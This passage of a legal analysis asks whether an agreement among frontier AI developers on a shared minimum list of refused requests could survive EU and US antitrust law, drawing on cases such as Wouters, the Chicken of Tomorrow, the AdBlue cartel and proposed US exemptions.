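Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of section 1. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and looser forms of coordination if they may affect trade between EU countries and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on production and technical development.

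A restriction "by object" is one so plainly harmful that the authority need not prove its effects. That is close to the American per se rule, but the companies can still ask for an exemption under the third paragraph. They must then meet all four of its conditions:

1. The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
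3. The restriction is necessary to achieve the benefit.
4. Enough competition remains in the market.

Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and they bear the burden of proof if someone challenges them.

### The Dutch lawyers and the accountants

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2002), usually called *Wouters*, is the leading European decision on professional ethics rules. In the early 1990s Dutch lawyers could form partnerships with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, but not with accountants. Wouters, a lawyer and a partner in the tax practice of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, wanted to practise law in Rotterdam under the firm's name. The bar refused, and he went to court.

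The Court found that the bar's rule restricted competition. Lawyers are businesses because they sell services for a fee and bear the financial risk. The bar was therefore an association of businesses, even though a statute had created it. Without the rule, clients could have bought legal and accounting work from a single firm, perhaps more cheaply. The challengers also suspected protectionism. They said the head of the bar had compared a law firm's union with an accounting firm to the marriage of a mouse and an elephant.

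The bar still won, because the Court held that Article 101 does not prohibit every restriction. A judge must first look at the rule's context and aims, then ask whether the restriction is inherent in pursuing those aims and whether it goes further than necessary. A Dutch accountant who audits a company has to give outsiders an honest opinion of its accounts, whereas a lawyer has to keep the client's secrets and act only for the client. The bar could reasonably think that one firm could not do both, even though some other EU countries allowed it. Because the rule fell outside the prohibition, the bar did not have to meet the four conditions for an exemption.

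Justice Stevens had refused to consider whether the American engineers were right about the dangers of bidding, but the European judges asked whether the lawyers' rule was needed and found that the bar had reasonable grounds for thinking so. They also accepted the rule's aim of protecting both clients and "the sound administration of justice", which matters to many people who never hire a lawyer. Developers defending Floor B, which covers pathogens and computer intrusion, would want a court to take the same approach.

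### How later cases narrowed the exception

In 2013 the Court considered the Italian geologists' code of conduct, which listed the dignity of the profession among the criteria for setting fees, alongside the quality and size of the job. The Court held that such a rule could restrict competition and left the Italian court to decide whether it was necessary to protect clients. A profession therefore cannot rely on a respectable aim alone to defend its rules.

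The larger change came in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), a European Court of Justice ruling on football. FIFA and UEFA, the sport's world and European governing bodies, required prior approval for any new competition between clubs and threatened to exclude clubs and players who took part in an unapproved one. The backers of a breakaway league challenged these rules. The court accepted that a sport may need common rules and a system of approval. But FIFA and UEFA also ran their own competitions, so they had a conflict of interest when ruling on a rival's. The court therefore held that their power must be subject to transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory criteria, and that courts must be able to review how they use it. AI developers would have the same conflict if they decided whether an outsider's model was safe enough to receive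 computing power.

The judgment also limited the *Wouters* exception. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* describes two relevant limits. The exception applies to rules that a body such as a professional or sporting association adopts for ethical or principled reasons, and it does not cover restrictions by object. The article criticizes the second limit as unnecessary and suggests it may have made the exception practically obsolete. A month after the judgment, the Court applied that limit to minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers.

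European and American law now reach much the same result on fees. The Virginia lawyers' fee schedule would probably be unlawful in Europe too, and the engineers' ban on competitive bidding might be as well. The two systems still differ over ethics rules that don't regulate prices.

Frontier developers would struggle to rely on what remains of *Wouters*, because they are companies selling products, not members of a profession, and an agreement to stop supplying a service might count as a restriction by object. An ethics code for AI engineers looks more like the Dutch bar's rule. But salaried engineers, unlike the bar's members, are not businesses, so Article 101 might not apply to their code unless their employers agreed to follow it.

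### The Chicken of Tomorrow

If the developers could not rely on *Wouters*, they would need an exemption. The closest example involving an ethical minimum comes from Dutch supermarkets. In February 2013 poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed that by 2020 the supermarkets would stop selling ordinary chicken and replace it with what they called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The new bird would grow more slowly, live for 45 days instead of 40, share a square metre with 18 others instead of 20, and get at least six hours of unbroken darkness. The plan also included environmental measures and stricter limits on antibiotics. Supermarkets could still sell chicken raised to higher standards.

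The supermarkets' agreement is very similar in structure to a refusal floor. The supermarkets sold about 95 percent of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, the same share that the four developers have in the invented market. Anyone who still wanted ordinary chicken would have had to go to a butcher, a market trader or a small supermarket outside the agreement.

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, published its analysis in January 2015. It found that the plan restricted competition because consumers would lose the choice of ordinary chicken, and then tested the plan against the four conditions.

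ACM's economists surveyed more than 1,600 consumers online to find out what the benefits were worth to them. In *Valuing Sustainability*, Jan Peter van der Veer (2015) explains the method, conjoint analysis, with a simplified choice between two chickens. One lived 40 days at 21 to the square metre and costs €8 a kilogram. The other lived 45 days at 19 to the square metre and costs €10. Someone who picks the second is willing to pay at least €2 more a kilogram for the better conditions. With enough such choices, an economist can estimate what consumers would pay for each improvement.

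| Effect of the plan | Euros per kilogram of chicken fillet |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | +0.68 |
| Environment | +0.14 |
| Public health | 0.00 |
| Total benefit | +0.82 |
| Extra cost | −1.46 |
| Net result for consumers | −0.64 |

ACM counted no public health benefit because the industry was going to meet its target for antibiotics anyway. ACM also assumed that shops would pass the whole extra cost on to their customers. On these figures, the plan left consumers worse off, so it failed the first two conditions.

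ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary. Supermarkets already competed by selling chicken with an animal-welfare label, and consumers were willing to pay almost €12 a kilogram extra for chicken with one star under that label, more than it cost. ACM's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that much could be gained by giving consumers better information. On the fourth condition, ACM questioned whether enough competition would remain, since all the large chains were taking part. It fined nobody and advised the organisers to change the plan.

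#### Was the test fair?

NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reported a Dutch poll, commissioned by an environmental group, in which 65 percent supported the agreements. The poll does not refute ACM's figures, because people can sincerely favour a rule and still not want to pay €1.46 a kilogram for it. But it raises the question of whether people's shopping choices are the right measure of an ethical rule.

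Van der Veer thought ACM's reasoning on necessity was weak, because labelled chicken was a niche product for shoppers who cared less about price, and a supermarket that replaced its cheapest chicken on its own might still lose many customers. He also pointed out that the method favours well-known causes, because consumers will not pay for a benefit they have never heard of. That would be a serious problem for safeguards against obscure biological risks.

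Another objection is that the agreement might have changed what people were willing to pay. Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022), in *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms*, suggest that a shopper feels worse about buying the cheap product once most others have given it up. In their made-up example, she would initially pay €5 for the ordinary product and €6 for the better one. Once half of all buyers have switched, she values the ordinary product at only €4, so she would pay €2 extra for the better one instead of €1. ACM's survey had told people whether many or few others chose each chicken, and the three researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed the answers. But for the Chicken of Tomorrow to break even, consumers' valuation would have had to rise by almost 80 percent, from €0.82 to €1.46.

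Later events mostly supported ACM. In September 2020, ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reported that virtually all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the failed plan had required. The supermarkets had made these improvements without an agreement. The abandoned plan may still have helped, because each chain had learned from it what its rivals were prepared to do.

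### The carmakers who agreed to do no better than the law

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces Article 101 across the EU, punished German carmakers for holding down a standard, whereas the Chicken of Tomorrow would have raised one. Their diesel cars removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue, which drivers had to refill. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information on how much AdBlue their cars would use.

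The carmakers' coordination was illegal whether or not their cars met emission limits. The Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said the companies had technology that could clean emissions better than the law required, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). By coordinating, they removed the risk that one of them would use it to win customers. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object. Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021) reported fines of about €502 million for Volkswagen and €373 million for BMW. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*, the Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because the case was novel.

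The European decision is better authority for the danger that a shared minimum becomes a ceiling, because the American smog case of 1969 ended in a settlement. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential parameter of competition between AI companies. If they are right, developers who agreed not to refuse more than the list required would be in much the same position as the carmakers.

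The Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about the cooperation it did not intend to act against. This letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) is useful to anyone drafting a standard, although it is not a formal decision. The department did not object to joint minimum quality requirements for some parts, because each carmaker could demand more and the requirements did not seem to make the cleaning less effective. It accepted a standard filler neck, which let drivers use any bottle or pump. It also accepted a common position on future legislation, provided the companies did not use those talks to coordinate what they sold.

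A refusal floor would let each developer refuse more than the minimum, which avoids the carmakers' problem. That alone would not make it lawful, since the supermarkets were also free to exceed their minimum. A refusal floor also takes something away from customers whose requests developers refuse, whereas the carmakers' joint quality requirements took away nothing that drivers were known to want.

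### Would a refusal floor qualify?

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors include a chapter on sustainability, which they define broadly enough to include human rights and animal welfare. Developers could argue that preventing epidemics also counts as sustainability, although the chapter was not written with AI in mind. Under the chapter, a shared sustainability standard is unlikely to raise concerns if it meets six conditions. The table applies them to Floor B.

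| Condition | Could Floor B meet it? |
|---|---|
| The process is transparent and all interested competitors can take part | Yes, if the developers invite the outsider |
| Companies that do not want to join need not comply | Yes, unless the developers put pressure on the outsider |
| Participants may set themselves higher standards | Yes |
| Participants exchange no sensitive commercial information beyond what the standard needs | Yes, if they share test questions and not sales figures or release plans |
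| Companies can adopt the standard later on fair terms | Yes |
| Either prices do not rise and quality does not fall significantly, or the participants' combined market share is at most 20 percent | Doubtful |

The last condition is the hard one to meet. The four developers have 95 percent of the market, so they would have to show that quality does not fall significantly. A security firm whose requests were refused under Floor B would say that the model it uses had become much worse, and many more customers would say the same under Floor C.

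An agreement that misses one of the six conditions is not automatically unlawful. The developers could still seek an exemption under the third paragraph of Article 101, and ACM's method shows how they might go about it. Suppose Floor B costs refused customers $30 million a year because they have to hire human specialists instead. The developers have 10 million subscribers, so the floor would break even if the average subscriber valued it at 25 cents a month:

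$30,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000 × 12) = $0.25

A survey might well find that much support. ACM counted what buyers would pay for chickens to live five extra days, even though the buyers don't benefit personally. Developers could likewise count what subscribers would pay to protect strangers. The survey would have to ask about all four developers refusing together, because a subscriber may see little point in paying for one model's refusal if another model will answer. But a challenger could argue that network testing is a separate market. Its customers would then bear all the loss, and the other subscribers' 25 cents might not count.

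The guidelines also recognise "collective benefits", such as cleaner air, which people enjoy whether or not they value them as shoppers. Customers must be among those who benefit, and their share must make up for their loss. If the 10 million subscribers are about 3 percent of the people the floor protects, the total benefit would have to be worth about $1 billion a year for the subscribers' share to reach $30 million. Cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be enough. However, the Commission expects evidence of benefits, and the developers would struggle to prove that the floor reduced the chance by that much.

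British competition law has a similar prohibition and exemption. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority went further than the Commission on climate change in its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, which lets companies count the benefits to all UK consumers, not just their own customers. Under that approach, the whole $1 billion would count. But the authority made this exception for climate change, and developers could not assume it would do the same for AI.

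Developers would also have to show that the shared minimum standard was necessary, much as they would have to answer an American challenger who proposed a less restrictive alternative. Van der Veer's point about cheap chicken would help them. ACM's reply that companies were already competing to do better would count against them wherever developers already refuse requests on their own.

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation on AI safety, including promises to help a leading rival, exchanges of information and common standards. They were optimistic that careful design could keep such cooperation within European law. Their optimism seems justified for shared tests and incident reports. A shared minimum standard for what models refuse is harder to keep within the law, because the agreement's purpose is to restrict what customers can buy.

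## Who could lawfully permit a shared floor?

In Europe, companies can defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it meets the four conditions for an exemption. American antitrust law has no comparable general exemption. Justice Stevens told the engineers to ask Congress for an exemption, and developers who want a refusal floor could also seek permission from a few other bodies. How much a permission would protect them depends largely on whether it also stops private suits.

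| Route, strongest first | Who grants it | Does it stop private suits? |
|---|---|---|
| A law that orders the refusals | Congress or a state legislature | Yes, for what the law orders |
| An exemption written into a statute | Congress | Yes, if the developers prove that they qualify |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president, with the attorney general's approval | Yes, if the developers keep to its terms |
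| State-action immunity | A state that authorises and supervises the floor | Yes under federal law, but another state's law may still apply |
| Protection for petitioning government | Nobody, because it applies automatically | Yes, but only for the petitioning |
| A registered research venture or standards body | Congress, once the venture has notified the agencies | No, but it limits the damages |
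| A letter or guidance from an agency | Justice Department or FTC | No |

### A law that orders the refusals

Developers would be safest if Congress required every model to refuse the listed requests, because they would then have nothing to agree on. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that Berkeley's rent ceilings were price-fixing. If the landlords had agreed on the same ceilings among themselves, they would have broken section 1. The Supreme Court upheld the ceilings because the city had imposed them on its own, and people who obey a law have not made an agreement with one another by doing so. For the same reason, a security firm turned away because of a refusal law would have no section 1 claim.

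American laws on frontier AI regulate how companies manage risk but let them decide what their models refuse. Tam's *United States* describes the main ones. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would add audits, pre-release evaluations and ways to shut down a dangerous system, but Congress has not passed them.

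A vague refusal law might not protect developers from antitrust liability. Suppose it required "reasonable safeguards against biological misuse", and the four developers met and decided that this meant refusing the same 200 questions. They would have agreed on a list that the law didn't specifically require. They would be much safer if a regulator wrote the list, or if each company wrote its own and the regulator approved it.

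A law requiring refusals could also conflict with the First Amendment. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects a model's answers, but a law requiring models to refuse political persuasion or adult fiction (Floor C) would face a serious challenge. A law covering detailed help with pathogens (Floor B) would be more likely to survive one. Congress could also require refusals only from models that federal agencies buy, much as the Brooks Act governs only federal engineering work.

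### An exemption from Congress

Congress can also exempt an agreement that would otherwise break antitrust law, but courts read exemptions narrowly.

A recent example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share information about cyber threats, and help one another against them, without violating antitrust law. Two developers could use it to warn each other about someone breaking into their computers, but it doesn't protect an agreement on what their models will refuse. The law is also temporary. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only to December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Developers who relied on a temporary exemption for a refusal floor would have to abandon the floor or risk a lawsuit when the exemption lapsed.

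#### The Banks-Schiff proposal

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a similar exemption for AI in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Their main concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers extracted from a rival's model. American companies say Chinese laboratories have done this to them on an industrial scale.

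The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or assistance on certain AI security risks. They could also agree to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, if they first sent written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department would not have to approve the restriction.

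The bill covers six risks:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
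- unauthorised access that creates one of them or benefits one of the four countries.

#### Would it cover refusal rules?

The bill's supporters mostly describe its second protection as covering delays. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the examples of a limited first release to trusted partners and a longer government review before release. But the bill's wording is broader. A developer whose model declines to explain how to make a virus more infectious has limited the "use" of AI, and has done so to reduce a listed risk. The second protection therefore seems to cover the pathogen part of Floor B.

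The exemption covers the part on computer intrusion less clearly. Code that could disable a power station is plausibly an offensive cyber weapon, but a routine test of a client's network, done with the client's permission, is harder to describe that way. A security firm that was refused help with such a test could argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

The bill covers almost none of Floor C. Adult fiction, legal advice and most political persuasion involve none of the six risks it lists. A refusal to help one of the four named countries with surveillance might qualify if the surveillance threatened American security, but a blanket refusal to do surveillance work for governments would not. The list doesn't cover Floor A either, although Floor A hardly needs an exemption.

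Even for pathogens, the developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows no more than an insubstantial part of the action to serve another purpose. Suppose 95 entries on a list of 100 refusals concerned biology and five concerned adult fiction. A judge might not consider five entries insubstantial, so the developers would do better to leave them out. An email saying that the floor would also stop customers moving to a more permissive rival could be evidence of another purpose too.

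The exemption is a defence that the developers would have to prove in court. If they proved it, it would defeat private claims as well as government ones, but it would not spare them the cost of a lawsuit. The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which covers section 5 and state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law. The attorney general could also obtain an order against a qualifying agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

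The bill's summary makes it sound stricter than its text is. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as unprotected. In the Senate text, that exclusion applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements that limit the release or use of AI. Those agreements also need not be limited to the companies' own models. Cloud companies might therefore claim protection for jointly denying computing power to an outsider whose model they considered dangerous. They would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, which would be difficult if they sold competing models. Congress could avoid this dispute by applying the exclusion to both kinds of cooperation.

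#### Where the proposal stands

The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. According to news reports in September, lawmakers had folded the proposal into the annual defence bill. If so, its passage depends on that bill. The House has passed its version, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the 2015 cyber law to 2035, but that is a separate measure and would not exempt an agreement on refusals.

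The final defence bill was still unsettled in November, and members of Congress were circulating language on chip exports to add to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after Democrats won both chambers. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The AI proposal would have supporters in the new Congress, since two of its House sponsors, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

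### Voluntary agreements for national defence

The president can already approve some agreements among competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence, allows companies to make "voluntary agreements" that the government sponsors and approves. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate the supply of masks, ventilators and other medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic.

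The procedure is demanding:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparedness programmes.
2. The sponsoring official consults the attorney general and the FTC's chairman, and then meets the companies under published rules. A federal official chairs the meetings and someone keeps a full transcript.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that no less anticompetitive agreement, and no course without an agreement, could reasonably achieve the purpose.
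4. The government publishes the finding. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

A company that keeps to the agreement has a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private suits and cases under similar state laws. The company loses the defence if it goes beyond the agreement's terms, or if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

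For Floor B, this route would spare the developers from having to show, as they would under the rule of reason, that refusing help with pathogens makes the market better for their customers, because national defence is itself an accepted purpose. The attorney general would still have to consider less restrictive alternatives, such as letting each developer refuse alone or admitting verified researchers. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so the computer-intrusion rules might also qualify. Rules on adult fiction or legal advice would be much harder to justify as national defence.

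The White House Accord does not provide the attorney general's finding or make a later list of refusals part of an approved agreement. Developers also need a willing official to start the process, and that official would have to consult the FTC's current chairman, who is sceptical of exemptions for AI companies. Any agreement might not outlast the administration that supported it.

### Permission from a state

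A state can sometimes protect a private agreement from federal antitrust law. This protection, called state-action immunity, comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court let California run a programme that limited raisin sales. The Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the Sherman Act at private businesses and had not meant to stop states from governing their own economies.

A state cannot simply give businesses permission to break federal law, however. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), California required wine producers to file their resale prices with the state and forbade distributors to sell for less. A distributor, Midcal, sold 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. When the state charged it, Midcal argued that the system itself violated the Sherman Act, and won. The Supreme Court set two conditions for immunity:

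1. The state has clearly stated that it wants to replace competition with the policy in question.
2. The state itself actively supervises how private parties carry the policy out.

California met the first condition because its law plainly required fixed prices. It failed the second because the producers set the prices and the state enforced them without reviewing whether they were reasonable.

#### The dentists on North Carolina's board

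An official body can fail the test too, as *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) showed. The board was a state agency that licensed dentists, and six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the businesses stopped whitening teeth.

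The FTC charged the board with an unfair method of competition. The board claimed immunity as a state agency, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. Because people active in the profession controlled the board, it needed the same active supervision as a private trade association, and nobody in the state government had reviewed its letters. The Court said that a supervisor must actually review the substance of a decision, rather than only have the power to do so, must be able to veto or change it, and must not take part in the market.

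So a state could not immunize the developers who share a refusal floor by appointing them to an official AI safety board and leaving them to write the list of refusals. A state official from outside the industry would have to examine each refusal and have the power to strike it out. If the list changed every month as new dangers appeared, the official would have to review the changes every month.

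#### California's SB 813

SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, shows how hard the test is to meet. In its original form, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models. Developers could choose to seek certification, and could then use it as a defence against claims that their model had caused injury or property damage.

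If one of these bodies certified only models that refused everything in Floor B, the developers would struggle, under the original text, to meet either condition from the wine case. A policy of certifying that developers have reduced risks is not clearly a policy that competitors should stop offering the same services. The attorney general would choose the body and could withdraw its designation, but would not have to approve each of its refusal rules, which is close to how California handled wine prices.

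The defence against injury claims would not help the developers against a security firm that has lost a service, because the firm would be bringing an antitrust claim. The legislature could improve the developers' position by naming the required refusals in the statute, or by requiring the attorney general to review each one before it took effect.

Even if California supervised the floor well, that would protect the developers only from federal antitrust law. A refused customer in Texas might still sue under Texas law, and California's approval would not necessarily defeat that claim. A federal law could also override California's scheme.

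### Asking for permission, and being encouraged

Competitors may jointly ask the government for almost anything, including a law that hurts their rivals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a partly deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hold back the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid this, even if the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers' business. Four years later, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, it applied the same rule to efforts to influence officials.

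The four developers could therefore draft a refusal law together, pay for a study that supports it and lobby for it, and the protection would hold against private suits even if the outsider could not afford to comply with the law. But they could not put the draft into practice among themselves while they waited for Congress to vote. They would also lose the protection if the campaign were a sham, meaning they did not want the law and were using the process itself to harm a competitor.

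An official's approval does not turn a private agreement into petitioning. In the mid-1930s, major oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners to keep prices from falling. At trial, they argued that federal officials had known about the buying and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials who "winked at" the programme could not have given it immunity, because Congress had specified how to get approval and the companies had not followed that procedure. A developer whose only permission is an informal telephone call from the White House would be in a similar position.

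### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. The original 1984 law covered joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, not the per se rule. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not triple that amount. In the earlier example of subscribers who lost $120 million, the developers would owe $120 million instead of $360 million, plus interest and legal fees.

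The act would suit a laboratory that the four developers set up to test how much their models help a novice with dangerous work, but not the floor itself. With some exceptions, its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' marketing, distribution or provision of products and services, and a floor is such an agreement. Just Security adds that the notification process assumes a formal contract, whereas researchers who discover a new danger may need to call their counterparts the same day.

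The 2004 extension covers a standards body that works openly, with balanced membership and a fair procedure, but it expressly excludes the companies that take part. If the developers took Floor B to such a body and a court later found the standard unlawful, the body might owe only actual damages while the developers still faced treble damages.

### Letters and guidance from the agencies

A company that is unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These letters do not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and the department can change its position.

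Just Security objects that the department's answers often take months, which is too slow for urgent security work. The delay matters less for refusals, because developers could wait a few months for an answer about a standing list. Getting a favourable answer would be harder. The department could fairly easily approve a joint test whose results each company uses as it likes, but the engineers' case gives it little basis for approving a shared list.

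General guidance reaches more companies. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some businesses were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, and not prices, output or business plans. A similar statement on AI could cover warnings about users who try to evade safeguards, but by the same logic it would not cover an agreement on what to refuse, because that concerns output.

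Congress passed a cybersecurity law 20 months after the statement. The Just Security article infers that the statement had left too much uncertainty, and argues that AI companies also need a law because guidance cannot protect them from private plaintiffs or state claims. The article is by people from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Banks-Schiff bill and supports it, so they have a stake in the question. They are still right about the limits of guidance, though a court may find an agency's view persuasive.

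#### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

In 2000 the two agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

The withdrawal made lawyers more cautious but changed little for a refusal floor. The guidelines included a "safety zone" in which the agencies ordinarily would not challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. The developers have 95 percent, so they would not have qualified. A separate zone for research required at least three comparable independent research efforts besides the joint one, which the invented market could not supply because it has only one outsider.

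The agencies sought public comments on new guidelines in 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still revising the guidelines in July. Just Security reports that RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organisations asked the agencies to address AI security. As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have published a replacement.

The leadership of the Justice Department's antitrust division may also change. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, has been running the division. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead it. Developers could not count on either man to honour an informal assurance given by the other.

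### The argument over an exemption

The "narrow waiver" that Amodei requested in September would cover only certain safety conversations, and CBS News reports that he did not think the government would need to take part in them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would not permit a refusal floor, since the companies would still need permission to act on what they had discussed. The Justice Department and the FTC also could not waive private plaintiffs' right to sue. For a waiver that covered private suits, Amodei would need an act of Congress or an agreement under section 708.

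OpenAI holds that it needs no exemption for its safety talks. The two companies' positions conflict less than they seem to, because talks about testing and incidents carry little antitrust risk, while limits on the speed of development carry a lot. A shared list of refusals would also carry high antitrust risk.

Most officials who have spoken on the subject oppose an exemption but not cooperation. The remarks below all come from Mondaq's account. Woodward suggested existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and said anyone from a frontier laboratory who had a concern "would get a meeting". Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said companies do not have to coordinate to make their products safe, and that "legitimate collaboration" on safety needs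 no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

Kanter's answer works for shared warnings and joint tests. It does not settle the matter for a refusal floor, because a court would still have to decide whether the floor counts as legitimate collaboration. Khan's point does not fully cover Floor B either, because a model that correctly answers a question about a pathogen is not defective in the ordinary sense, even if somebody misuses the answer.

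The other side's best evidence is how cautious company lawyers are in practice. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Felstead has also argued that uncertainty about the law discourages useful cooperation. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may hold the companies back too. Because a company that does not want to help a rival can cite legal advice as its reason, it is hard to tell how much of this caution is due to antitrust law.

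Most of the anonymous antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November opposed an exemption, but many of them welcomed guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its panel is not a representative sample. One expert argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repair an outdated law. Another thought that explicit coordination does need an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope, and a third preferred direct regulation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For a shared floor, however, section 708 is the only route that needs no new law.

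Critics also suspect the companies' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said in September, meaning that the largest developers would use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to organise safety talks. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, also opposes an exemption.

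This suspicion applies to a refusal floor mainly when joining it is expensive. Declining a request costs little, but checking the identity of every biologist who asks for an exception could cost a lot. A checking system that cost each developer $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent at one with $50 million. A law or exemption that made such a system a condition of taking part would favour the largest developers, whatever their reasons for wanting it. Congress could reduce that advantage by requiring them to let smaller companies use a shared system for a fee proportional to each smaller company's sales.
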